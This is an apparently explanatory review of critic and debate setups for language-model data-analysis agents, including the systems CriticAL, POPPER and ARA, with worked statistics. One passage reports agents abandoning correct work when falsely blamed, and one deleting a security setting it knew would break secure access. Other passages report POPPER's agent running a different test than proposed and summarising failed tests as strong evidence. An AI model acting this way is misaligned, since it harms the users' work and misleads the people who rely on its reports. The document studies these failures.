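To explain the split, Parmar and colleagues consider one item of output, such as a flagged cell or a step in a workflow. Let *g* be the chance that the Generator got it right, *c* the chance that the Critic judges it correctly, and *f* the chance that the Generator repairs an error once the Critic has caught it. (They write these as p_g, p_c and p_r.)

| The item is | The Critic | Outcome | Probability |
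|---|---|---|---|
| Right | approves | Stays right | *g* × *c* |
| Right | objects | Becomes wrong | *g* × (1 − *c*) |
| Wrong | objects | Becomes right, if the repair works | (1 − *g*) × *c* × *f* |
| Wrong | approves | Stays wrong | (1 − *g*) × (1 − *c*) |

Only the two middle rows change anything, so debate helps when

(1 − *g*) × *c* × *f* > *g* × (1 − *c*)

This assumes that the Generator accepts every objection. If it instead accepts the same share of sound and unsound objections, both sides shrink by the same factor and the condition doesn't change. When every repair works (*f* = 1), the condition reduces to *c* > *g*, so the Critic must be right more often than the Generator.

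Error detection easily meets this condition. Of every 100 cells that Claude flagged when working alone, about 28 were faulty. The Critic can only keep or remove a flag, so *f* is 1. If the Critic judges 80% of flags correctly, it would remove about 58 of the 72 false alarms and lose about 6 of the 28 real errors, which is a large net gain.

For workflows, Parmar and colleagues put *g* at 0.81, *c* at 0.48 and *f* at about 0.2. *f* is low because a Generator that must write a new step may well get that wrong too. Out of 100 steps, 81 are right, and the Critic spoils about 42 of them. It catches about 9 of the 19 wrong ones, and the Generator repairs about 2 of those. The predicted loss is therefore 40 points, but they measured a loss of 7.

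Part of the mismatch comes from how they estimated *c*. The 0.48 is the share of steps added in debate that addressed a real problem, not the share of existing steps that the Critic judged correctly. Their extended formula does not fix this. It multiplies the net effect by (1 − *ρβ*), where *ρ* measures how far the steps depend on one another and *β* how many further steps one bad objection corrupts. They intend this factor to capture how harm spreads through a workflow, but it makes the predicted harm smaller, and if *ρβ* exceeds 1, the formula predicts a benefit instead.

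A deeper problem is that *c* combines two abilities, catching wrong answers and leaving right ones alone. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured them separately on 100 olympiad mathematics problems, of which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 unaided. When the same model reviewed its own solutions, it caught 85% of the wrong ones but also rejected 35% of the right ones. gpt-oss-20b, a reviewer from another model family, caught only 56% of the wrong ones but rejected just 2% of the right ones. The final score was 58 with self-review, not a significant improvement, and 64 with gpt-oss-20b.

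Self-review did little damage only because Gemini rarely changed its answers in response. It rejected 18 correct answers when reviewing its own work, but changed only three of them, all to wrong answers.

Pushing a model to be more critical tends to make it fix more of its wrong answers but keep fewer of its right ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, told a small Llama model to look for errors in its own answers. It fixed 49% of its wrong answers, up from 29% when they just asked the question again, but kept 68% of its right ones, down from 91%.

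Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, expresses the break-even point using two rates, the share of wrong answers that a reviewer fixes and the share of right answers that it spoils. If 75% of the answers are right to begin with, the first rate must be three times the second for the reviewer to break even. If 95% are right, it must be 19 times the second. A reviewer with the same two rates can therefore improve a mediocre analyst's work and make a good analyst's work worse.

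### How well the condition predicts

Parmar and colleagues report that the condition correctly predicts the direction of the effect in all nine task types they tested. Their table lists ten, but the effect was zero in one of them.

The Meta researchers first thought that a Critic helps with detecting errors but not with generating new content. Then they asked Claude to propose corrections for the faulty cells in MaTElDa, and the Critic raised F1 from 0.206 to 0.467, even though this task is generation. On a task that called for one overall description of a table, the Critic lowered accuracy from 0.920 to 0.770. They concluded that a Critic helps when it can check each item separately against the data. They proposed this condition to explain these results, so the same results are a weak test of it.

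The researchers report only two of the nine effects as significant, those for detecting and for repairing errors in MaTElDa. At least five of the others are too small to distinguish from zero, so predicting their signs correctly means little. The researchers describe the Critic's accuracy only as "high" or "low", which is too vague when the Generator is already good. When deciding whether two records matched, Claude alone was right 98% of the time. For every 100 answers, a Critic that was right 95% of the time would correct about 2 wrong ones and make about 5 right ones wrong. The researchers rate the Critic's accuracy on this task as high and count the prediction as a success because the debate got one more question right out of 50.

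Another result they offer as confirmation may be partly an artifact. The debate lowered scores by 6.3 points on workflows where Claude alone had scored at least 0.95, and raised them by 3.2 points where it had scored below 0.60. The condition predicts this pattern, but chance could also produce it. A perfect plan can only get worse, and a plan that was bad through bad luck will tend to improve on a second try whatever the Critic does.

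They also tested the condition on 19 comparisons from eight earlier papers and found no false positives. The paper shows ten of the 19. In eight of those, the condition correctly predicted that debate would help. In the other two, the prediction was "hurts/neutral" and the outcome was "mixed", so the prediction would be hard to count as wrong. The table also leaves out *g*, so readers cannot calculate the inequality themselves.

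One of the two mixed results comes from *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025). The table lists five question-answering benchmarks for this paper, but Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks, including two in mathematics and two in programming. Parmar and colleagues rate critics as accurate in both fields and expect debate to help there.

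The method closest to a critic and a defender is Multi-Persona, in which an "angel" and a "devil" take opposite sides before a judge. With GPT-4o-mini, it cut accuracy from 71.7% to 51.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 58.1% to 45.8% on a set of short programming tasks. Across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, it never significantly beat a single agent that reasoned step by step.

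But another method, AgentVerse, which runs the programs and shows the agents the results, raised accuracy on a second programming benchmark from 66.7% to 85.6%. These cases suggest that agents have to carry out a check, not just have one available.

To use the condition in advance, an analyst needs to estimate *g* and *c* from a pilot with known answers. Reitich found that on arithmetic problems, rates from one sample predicted the accuracy in a new sample to within about 0.8 points, but the average error grew to 7.1 points when the new sample contained problems of a single level of complexity. The chance of repair also varies between models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that stronger models make fewer errors but ones that are harder to fix, and reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's.

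Parmar and colleagues also devised a rough guide that needs no pilot. It consists of three questions: does the task call for several separate items, could someone check each one by looking at the source table, and is the range of possible answers small? Two yes answers predict that debate will help. The guide sorts their own tasks correctly, but they have not yet tried it on new ones.

### A critic that runs code and a generator that wants evidence

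The researchers then tried to fix the confusion by letting the Critic write and run Python code on the table, which made it a grounded critic. They also told the Generator to act only on objections that cite specific evidence in the data.

| Set-up (Claude 4 Sonnet, workflows) | Factual consistency | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.814 | |
| One agent that checks its own work with code | 0.801 | −1.3 |
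| Critic without code | 0.743 | −7.0 |
| Critic with code | 0.817 | +0.3 |
| Critic with code, and a Generator that requires evidence | 0.867 | +5.3 |

Letting the Critic run code stopped the harm, and adding the evidence rule produced a significant gain. In a separate test with a Critic that could not run code, the evidence rule reduced the share of objections that Claude accepted from 95.3% to 60.3%. This one-line instruction to the Generator gave some of the protection against over-rejection that CoDaS relies on its Defender to provide.

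Self-checking with the same tools did not help. Parmar and colleagues argue that a model checks its own work about as accurately as it produced it, so *c* is close to *g* and there is little to gain. They conclude that a separate, adversarial Critic is essential, but their experiment does not prove this because they never gave the self-checking agent the evidence rule. Without that rule, the separate Critic scored only 1.6 points higher than the self-checking agent (0.817 versus 0.801), on slightly different sets of tasks. Most of the improvement came after they added the rule.

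Tanveer's results suggest that changing the model may matter more than changing the role. Zhang and colleagues found that all four debate methods they tried did better when the agents used two different models.

A few lines of code could also raise factual consistency, the score that improved by 5.3 points with the debate. It measures only whether each step names a real column, so the code could compare the names with the table's header and delete every step that doesn't match. Any workflow with steps left would then score a perfect 1. This deterministic check would not improve the remaining steps, but it is unclear whether the debate did, because the researchers report no cell accuracy for this experiment. They do recommend such a check for real use.

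Independent evidence from newer models also supports the evidence rule. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) let agents finish a task correctly or inherit correct work, then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agents had no access to the facts needed to check the claim, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information. The 14 models damaged the work in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. In one case, GPT-5.6-Sol deleted a website's security certificate setting even though it had recognized that doing so would break secure access to the site.

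A rule that required new, checkable evidence before an agent undid verified work cut the share of damaged runs from 41.9% to 13.2% for the two models tested. But every accusation in these tasks was false, so the results don't show whether the rule would also block true objections.

### Judging associations without an answer key

A critic that reviews candidate findings usually has a simpler task than one that reviews workflows. The judge either keeps or rejects the finding, and a rejected false finding doesn't need a replacement, so *f* is 1. The critic therefore helps if *c* exceeds *g*, the share of candidate findings that are real.

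This means that the better a system's fixed checks are, the more accurate a critic that runs after them must be to help. Suppose 40 of 100 candidate findings are real and the critic judges 70% of them correctly. It removes 42 of the 60 false findings and loses 12 of the 40 real ones, so it helps. Now suppose fixed checks have already removed most of the false findings, and 80 of every 100 that reach the critic are real. The same critic removes 14 of the 20 false findings and loses 24 of the 80 real ones, so it does harm. This calculation treats the two mistakes as equally bad, and a researcher who fears false findings more than missed ones could still choose to use the critic.

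In practice, nobody knows *g* or *c* for real associations. The faulty cells in MaTElDa are known because someone put the errors there, but there is no list of which links between phone use and depression are genuine. Agreement between the agents cannot replace such a list, because they can agree on something false.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) includes a small test of critics that work on causal questions without knowing the answers. GPT-5.2 abandoned 20% of its correct answers when the researchers asked only whether it was sure, but none when they criticized its reasoning without telling it that it had been wrong. This result favours critics that make specific objections, but the main test used only 20 correct answers per model, so a critic with a true reversal rate of 10% would still produce no reversals about one time in eight.

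Parmar and colleagues say that a Critic's accuracy depends on whether it can find evidence in the data and whether that evidence settles the question. Objections to associations often fail to meet one of these conditions. A critic that adjusts the link between phone use and depression for sleep can cite a real number, but its objection might still be wrong, because phone use may cause depression partly by worsening sleep.

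A critic that attributes the finding to shift work has no evidence to cite if the survey did not record working hours. The critic would be right in the invented survey, but a Generator that acts only on evidence would dismiss the objection and keep the false finding.

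## POPPER and CriticAL: critics that must state their objections as statistical tests

Parmar and colleagues told their Generator to act only on objections backed by evidence, but a language model still judged whether the evidence was good enough. Two systems from Stanford University, CriticAL and POPPER, make that judgment with statistical tests computed by code. In CriticAL, a language model can object to a statistical model only by writing a test, and the objection counts only if the statistical model fails that test. In POPPER, agents derive testable predictions from a hypothesis, and a fixed formula determines whether the results are strong enough to accept the hypothesis. Neither system has a defender agent.

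### CriticAL: objections checked by simulation

*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) automates a standard method, the posterior predictive check. An analyst fits a statistical model to data, uses the fitted model to simulate many new datasets, and looks for ways the real data stand out among them.

Take the invented survey in which shift work explained the link between phone use and depression, and suppose a model predicts depression from night-time phone use alone. It will reproduce the overall rates of 34% for users and 16% for non-users. But because it leaves out shift work, it will put depression among shift workers at about 30%, when the real figure is 40%. The analyst simulates 1,000 surveys from the model and calculates the depression rate among shift workers in each. Nearly all the results fall between 26% and 34%, and none reaches 40%. The p-value is

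p = (simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one) ÷ (all simulated datasets)

Here it is below 0.001, so the model is missing something about shift workers.

Choosing a revealing statistic, such as the depression rate among shift workers, normally takes an expert. CriticAL has GPT-4 Turbo choose instead, showing it the model's code and a description of the dataset's columns but neither the data nor the model's predictions. In most of the experiments, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 24 statistics as short Python functions, which fixed code then ran. To account for the number of tests, the code applies the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by that number, so with 24 tests a p-value must start below about 0.002 to stay below 0.05. The language model then explains each significant failure in words.

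Many of CriticAL's statistics split the data by a column, as the shift-work one does. CriticAL could therefore expose a confounder that the model omitted, but only if the survey recorded it.

To test whether a plain language-model critic invents problems, Li and colleagues made up a dataset on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Radon levels depended on local uranium and on the floor where the gas was measured. Two decoy columns, county and soil, had no effect. The starting model left out the floor. Each critic produced 20 criticisms, and CriticAL's tests eliminated 15 of its 20. The remaining five were correct: four pointed to the missing floor, and one noted that the model got the range of radon levels wrong. The plain critic also saw the data and the predictions, but it gave generic advice that often led a revising model to add every column, including the decoys. This is one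 case study, and it does not report how often the plain critic invented problems.

A larger experiment, which did not include the plain critic, measured CriticAL's false alarm rate. When the model matched the process that had generated the data, the share of runs in which CriticAL reported a problem closely tracked the chosen threshold, so a threshold of 0.05 gave false alarms about 5% of the time. CriticAL also found more real faults than tests of the mean and variance alone.

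A known weakness of the check is that it uses the same data to fit and test the model. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, show that this can make the p-values unreliable, and that comparing the simulations with held-out data fixes the problem. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) applies the same family of checks to statistical models written by language models, and uses the failures to guide repairs. It warns against treating a program that runs and returns numbers as evidence that the model is sound.

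### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

POPPER starts from a sentence, such as "Gene GRAP2 regulates the production of interleukin-2", whereas CriticAL needs a model written as code. Interleukin-2 (IL-2) is a signalling molecule of the immune system. In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) named POPPER after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can refute theories but never prove them.

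A design agent first proposes something that should be true if the hypothesis is true and false otherwise. For GRAP2, it proposed that tissues with more GRAP2 activity should also have more IL-2 activity. The agent sees descriptions of the available tables but not their contents. It then criticizes its own proposal, checking whether the test repeats an earlier one, whether the data can support it, and whether the predicted pattern could appear even if the hypothesis were false.

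A separate language model, the relevance checker, scores how relevant the proposal is to the hypothesis, from 0.1 to 1.0. In the published GRAP2 run, proposals that scored 0.8 went ahead, and those that scored 0.6 were sent back for replacement. An execution agent then writes and runs the code, choosing a suitable test while doing so, and reports a p-value. Fixed code combines the p-value with the earlier results and either accepts the hypothesis or starts another test, up to a set limit.

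The "falsification" in the title refers to refuting the null hypothesis, which here is that GRAP2 does *not* regulate IL-2. POPPER's design agent is told to look for tests that give "strong evidence for the main hypothesis", so POPPER is closer to a defender who must meet a strict standard of proof than to a critic. The self-criticism and the relevance check come before each test, and no agent argues against the result afterward.

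### Adding up the evidence

POPPER uses e-values because stopping at the first small p-value would let it accept too many false hypotheses. If it ran up to five independent tests of a false hypothesis and stopped whenever a p-value fell below 0.1, it would accept the hypothesis 41% of the time. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, such bets make no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence that it is false.

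POPPER converts each p-value with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1

The published runs match κ = 0.5, which gives e = 1 ÷ (2√p). A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, a p-value of 0.25 becomes 1, and a p-value of 1 becomes 0.5. When the null hypothesis is true, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average e-value is exactly 1.

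POPPER then multiplies the e-values, like a gambler who puts each payout on the next bet. If no bet is profitable on average, given the results so far, then the whole sequence isn't either, no matter how the gambler decides when to quit. So if the null hypothesis is true, the final product averages at most 1. It can reach 10 at most a tenth of the time, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. In general, accepting a hypothesis only when the product reaches 1/α keeps the false-positive rate at or below α.

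Huang and colleagues set α at 0.1, so the product must reach 10. Here is an invented example for the hypothesis that night-time phone use causes depression, with a different dataset for each test.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time users score higher on a depression questionnaire | 0.04 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Night-time users take more sick leave for depression | 0.30 | 0.91 | 2.28 |
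| In a diary study, mood is lower after nights of heavier use | 0.01 | 5.00 | 11.41 |

The second test slightly weakened the evidence, and the third raised it past 10, so POPPER would stop and accept the hypothesis. This flexibility requires a strict conversion from p-values, under which a single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reach 10 alone.

The proof relies on several conditions. If the null hypothesis is true, every pattern the agents test for must be absent. Each p-value must be valid given all earlier results, so the agents must choose each test without seeing the data it will use. The language models' training must also be independent of those data, which is doubtful for public databases that many papers discuss. The decision to stop testing must depend only on results already obtained. Code guarantees this last condition, but the others depend largely on the language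 models.

### False positives and power

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on DiscoveryBench, which has 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, and on hypotheses about which genes regulate IL-2 or interferon-gamma, another immune signal. For the gene tasks, the agents could use 22 tables with about 85 million records. The true hypotheses came from a CRISPR screen, an experiment that alters thousands of genes and measures the effects. The researchers made false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data to remove real associations. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and were limited to three tests on DiscoveryBench and five on the gene tasks.

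Power is the share of true hypotheses that a method accepts.

| Method | False positives: DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | Interferon-gamma | Power: DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% | 71.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% | 74.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
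| POPPER with likelihoods guessed by a language model | 15.2% | 1.6% | 18.0% | 42.8% | 18.5% | 35.7% |
| Coding agent that criticizes and revises its own work | 11.7% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 47.6% | 18.3% | 6.7% |

POPPER's false-positive rates were close to or below the 10% target. Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, produced up to three times as many false positives as intended. It assumes that the tests are independent and that their number is fixed in advance. Ordinary self-criticism kept false positives fairly low but missed most of the real gene effects.

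The relevance checker matters most for the question of whether a language model's judgment can add anything to fixed statistics. Removing it quadrupled false positives on the IL-2 task, with the formula unchanged. Without debating anyone, the checker assesses only whether a proposed test bears on the hypothesis, which the formula cannot do. It is somewhat lenient, rating about 85% of proposals as strongly relevant, compared with 77% for three of the researchers who judged 90 proposals themselves.

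Changing the language model had an even larger effect. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false positive rate rose to 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on IL-2. With OpenAI's o1, the rates were 9.1% and 3.1%, but o1 also accepted only 33.6% of the true IL-2 hypotheses. The mathematical guarantee evidently offers little protection when the agents do not meet its conditions.

Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians also tried 18 of the IL-2 tasks, half of which had false hypotheses. Their error rates did not differ significantly from POPPER's, but with only nine tasks of each kind, a difference would have had to be very large to be significant. POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

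### Strong results from the wrong tests

Huang and colleagues used o1 to sort 128 failed runs by cause, and people agreed with 93.3% of the labels they checked. The most common cause, in 35.9% of runs, was misinterpreting a p-value, for instance by ignoring an assumption behind the test. Weak or inconclusive tests accounted for 28.1%, tests that did not follow from the hypothesis for 17.2%, and faulty code or methods for 8.6%. Only one run failed because of invented data or results.

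One published false positive concerns the hypothesis that the gene RAB39A regulates IL-2. The first two tests gave p-values of 0.0543 and 1.0, and the product of their e-values was about 1.07. For the third, the design agent proposed checking whether genetic variants near RAB39A were linked to immune traits that involve IL-2. The execution agent instead looked up variants that affect how active RAB39A itself is in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. It found one with a p-value of 2.81 × 10⁻¹³ and reported that the test had passed. The product rose to about 1.01 million, and POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

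The p-value was for a different question, since a variant can change RAB39A's activity whether or not RAB39A affects IL-2. The relevance checker could not catch the switch because it scored the proposal before the execution agent ran anything. A critic that compared the finished code with the proposal might have caught it. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) distinguishes how efficiently an automated system collects data from what those data test, and the RAB39A analysis failed on the second count.

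POPPER can reach a correct verdict through a poor test. It correctly concluded that the gene LCP2 regulates IL-2, with a final product of 22.68. The first test's p-value defaulted to 1.0 because the agent looked at a shortened list of gene names and wrongly concluded that LCP2 was missing. The second test also gave 1.0, and the third gave 0.0942. Almost all the evidence came from the fourth, which found LCP2 more active in immune tissues than elsewhere (p = 0.00008).

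Many genes are more active in immune tissues without regulating IL-2. In the RAB39A run, the design agent had rejected the same kind of test for this reason. In the LCP2 run, it dropped a different test because a third factor might affect both genes, then chose this one, which is open to the same objection. The execution agent also printed all 54 tissues in order of LCP2 activity before deciding which three to count as immune. The three it chose ranked first, second and fourth. The choice is biologically reasonable, but the proof does not hold if the agent sees the data first.

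POPPER's closing summary then described the first two tests as showing a strong correlation and significant interactions, though both had p-values of 1.0. A human or AI judge who read only the summary would have thought the evidence much stronger than it was.

### Counting the same data more than once

The GRAP2 run also reached the right answer, but all four of its tests used the same table of gene activity across tissues. They examined the correlation between GRAP2 and IL-2, how often both genes were active in the same tissue, the correlation after adjusting for a third gene, and whether the correlation was stronger than for random genes. The p-values were 0.031, 0.183, 0.028 and 0.056. After three tests the product was 9.91, just short of 10, and the fourth raised it to 20.94.

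These are largely four versions of one result. If the first correlation is high, even by chance, the later ones probably will be too, so the later p-values are not valid given the earlier ones. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that e-values can be combined however they depend on one another, but that holds for averaging them, not multiplying them. The average for GRAP2 is 2.3, far below 10.

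The harm depends on how the agent behaves. Counting one test five times would produce a false positive just under 10% of the time, because the conversion from p-values is so conservative. But an agent might repeat only the promising tests. If it repeated its first test whenever the p-value was below 0.25, and otherwise switched to new data and counted one test there four times, its false-positive rate would be about 15%.

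The GRAP2 code contains a smaller flaw of the same kind. The third test was a permutation test with 500 shuffles. If no shuffled correlation had matched the real one, the p-value would have been zero, and the formula would have returned an infinite e-value. The code for the first test avoided this by adding one to both counts.

### Valid p-values and many hypotheses

More recent models still struggle to produce the p-values that POPPER needs. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 425 questions with real datasets and let them choose the test. GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion on 58.3% of the hard tasks, but it reached the right conclusion and reported a p-value close to the expert one on only 30.5%. On the easy tasks, the figures were 92.9% and 64.7%. The definition of "close" was fairly generous, since anything from about 0.014 to 0.14 counted if the expert p-value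 was 0.05.

In one cancer dataset, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values but still used ordinary linear regression, and it reported a strong association that depended on them. A rank-based test found no significant association. Miao and colleagues did not grade the choice of method, and in explaining why, they acknowledge that some mismatches may reflect a different but defensible analysis. They also trained a small model for hypothesis testing, and its larger version did slightly better on the hard tasks, at 65.8% and 33.0%.

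POPPER's guarantee also covers only one hypothesis at a time. If it tested 100 hypotheses, 40 of them true, with the error rates it had on the IL-2 task, it would accept about 23 true ones and 5 false ones. If only 5 were true, it would accept about 3 true ones and 8 false ones, so most of its findings would be wrong even though its false-positive rate was the same. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) considers a system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight and gives a computer-checked proof for a procedure that limits the share of false findings as results arrive.

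Huang and colleagues suggested e-BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values, but did not test it with POPPER. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies e-values across many hypotheses that a language model proposes about another AI model's behaviour. For *m* hypotheses and a tolerated share *q* of false findings, e-BH finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th-largest e-value is at least *m* ÷ (*k* × *q*), and reports the top *k* hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses and *q* at 10%, a lone finding must have an e-value of at least 1,000.

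This would work badly with POPPER as it stands, because POPPER stops collecting evidence once the product exceeds 10. RAB39A, the false positive, would survive easily, but GRAP2 and LCP2, with e-values of 20.94 and 22.68, would survive only if nearly half of the 100 hypotheses did.

### Why confounded associations pass

The invented survey breaks the condition that every tested pattern must be absent when the null hypothesis is true, because the null hypothesis is true there and shift work still produces the association. The survey's p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ converts to an e-value of about 70,000, so POPPER would accept the hypothesis after one test.

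More tests on similar data would not help, because tests that look varied can share a confounder. In the earlier example, shift work could explain all three results, since people who work nights may use their phones more, take more sick leave for depression and feel worse the next day.

Even a decisive objection would have little effect. Suppose an agent compared people with the same working hours and found no association at all, with a p-value of 1. That result should be enough to reject the hypothesis, but it would only halve the product, from 70,000 to 35,000. No single result can rule out a hypothesis in POPPER, whereas CoDaS rejects a candidate outright for failing certain checks.

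The reported false-positive rates do not measure how often POPPER accepts a false hypothesis because of a confounder, since shuffling the columns removed confounded associations along with real ones. The CRISPR screen could have provided harder test cases, namely genes that had no effect on IL-2 in the experiment but correlate with it in the unshuffled tables. Two genes can correlate across tissues because both are active in immune cells, which are more numerous in some tissues than in others.

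POPPER's formula would work equally well on results from new experiments, which Fa and Culjak consider necessary to settle such claims. If researchers assigned people at random to give up their phones at night, working hours could not confound the comparison. But Huang and colleagues ran POPPER only on existing data.

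## ARA: attacking a causal analysis with simulated data

POPPER can accept a false hypothesis because of a confounded association. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) presents the AI-based Epidemiology Research Assistant (ARA), which is meant to expose this kind of error before an analysis runs on real data. ARA generates artificial datasets with a known true effect, breaks a causal assumption in some of them, and checks whether the analysis code reports the problem.

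ARA targets silent failures, in which code runs without error and returns an effect estimate even though the causal assumptions behind it are false. In the invented survey, for example, shift work explained the whole link between phone use and depression. A script that ignored shift work would report that night-time phone use raises the risk of depression by 18 percentage points (95% interval 13 to 23), and nothing in the output would look wrong.

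*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines silent errors more broadly, as any plausible but wrong answer, including one computed from the wrong rows. It reports such answers in 405 of the 580 runs in which DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent, scored zero.

### Assumptions that data cannot confirm

An identification assumption is a claim about the world that must be true for a calculation on observational data to give a causal effect. One example is "no unmeasured confounding", which holds if night-time phone users and non-users are comparable once the analyst has adjusted for everything the survey recorded. Other study designs rely on other assumptions, which *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) sets out formally.

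| Design | Comparison | Assumption | How a simulation can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | People who are alike on the recorded variables | No unmeasured confounding | Add a common cause and delete its column |
| Difference-in-differences | Changes over time in a treated and an untreated group | Without treatment, both would have changed by the same amount | Give the treated group a steeper trend |
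| Regression discontinuity | People just above and just below a cut-off for treatment | The two sides are otherwise comparable | Let some people manipulate their scores to cross the cut-off |
| Instrumental variable | People whom an outside factor, such as a lottery, made more or less likely to get treatment | The factor affects the outcome only through the treatment | Give the factor a direct effect on the outcome |

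### From a question to a tested script

ARA starts from a research question and a description of the dataset's columns. A Principal Investigator agent writes a protocol that states the effect to estimate, the design, the assumptions and the diagnostics. A Reviewer agent then challenges the assumptions and checks that the protocol includes robustness tests. The Investigator revises the protocol for at least two rounds, and the Reviewer may approve it only when no objection remains. Both agents run on versions of GPT-5.2. The Reviewer is a critic that works from the text of the protocol, and ARA has no defender.

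Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then carry out two tasks in parallel. In the first, they choose which assumptions to attack and write a structural causal model, a set of equations specifying how each variable depends on the others. Code uses these equations to generate a baseline dataset that satisfies the assumptions and up to three that violate them. It can also set the true effect to zero, which exposes a script that reports an effect even when there is none. The simulated columns have the same names and types as the real ones, but ARA does not try to match their values to the real data.

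The other task is to write the analysis script, without access to the true effect. ARA checks that the script runs, and an auditing agent compares it with the protocol. The script then runs on the artificial datasets, where it must recover the true effect and its diagnostics must detect the planted violations. If it fails at any stage, a fixing agent tries to repair it. After five failed repairs, ARA writes a new script. After 12 such cycles, it stops and returns the latest version, so the final script may not have passed the tests.

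### How a hidden confounder moves an estimate

Suppose night-time phone use raises the risk of depression by 5 percentage points and shift work raises it by 30. Half the population works shifts, but the survey does not record who does. A simulation can strengthen the confounding by making night-time phone use more common among shift workers and less common among everyone else.

| Shift workers who use phones at night | Others who do | Users with depression | Non-users with depression | Estimated effect (points) |
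|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| 60% | 40% | 33% | 22% | 11 |
| 70% | 30% | 36% | 19% | 17 |
| 80% | 20% | 39% | 16% | 23 |

The true effect is 5 points in every row. The estimate follows the formula

estimate = true effect + (share of shift workers among users − share among non-users) × effect of shift work on depression

In the last row, this is 5 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 30 = 23. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains that the bias depends on the confounder's links to the treatment and to the outcome. If either link is zero, there is no bias.

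If the survey recorded working hours, adjusting for them would bring the estimate back to 5 in every row. Without them, no diagnostic that uses only phone use and depression can detect the confounding, because a population with no confounding and a true effect of 23 points would produce the same figures, 39% and 16%.

A placebo test can sometimes detect a hidden confounder by using another column of the data. The analyst looks for an "effect" on something the treatment could not have caused, often an outcome from before the treatment, as *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) describes. Suppose the survey also asks whether people were diagnosed with depression before they owned a phone, and 20% of shift workers and 5% of others say yes. In the population in the last row, 17% of night-time users and 8% of non-users would have an earlier diagnosis. Phones cannot have caused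 that gap, so the groups must differ in some other way.

But if everyone had started shift work recently, earlier diagnoses might be equally common in both groups. The placebo test would then find nothing, even though the main estimate would still be 18 points too high. *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies* (2022) likewise says that an association in a placebo test raises serious concerns, while finding none only supports the causal conclusion.

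No diagnostic can reliably detect a planted confounder that leaves no trace in the recorded columns, however often ARA's fixing agent rewrites the script. If the confounder does leave a trace, the script can pass by including the right placebo test, but a real confounder might leave no trace. Claude also writes both the violations and the script that must detect them, so it may plant mainly problems it would think to test for.

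### Results on 33 questions

Girshovitz and colleagues tested ARA on 33 of the 174 questions in the benchmark by Sawarni and colleagues. Each question comes with a real dataset and a reference analysis. Most of the benchmark comes from political science, and the rest from textbooks. ARA answered two versions of each question: an explicit one that specified the effect and the design, and a vague one without those hints. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a single script for each, with no protocol, audit or repairs.

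| Out of 33 questions | Explicit: single script | Explicit: ARA | Vague: single script | Vague: ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence interval | 7 | 11 | 5 | 13 |
| No usable output at all | 7 | 9 | 5 | 11 |
| Interval on the opposite side of zero from the reference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average cost per question | $0.15 | $12.83 | $0.14 | $11.94 |

On explicit questions, ARA's estimates were closer to the reference estimates than the single script's were (average relative error of 29.85% versus 39.27%), but on vague questions the single script's were closer. ARA identified the treatment variable in vague questions more often (83% versus 75%).

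Agreement with the reference is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Sawarni and colleagues note that each reference is one of several defensible analyses, and that equally valid choices could give different estimates. *CausalVerify* (2026) describes its similar benchmark as measuring "recovery of benchmark-fixed estimates, nothing more".

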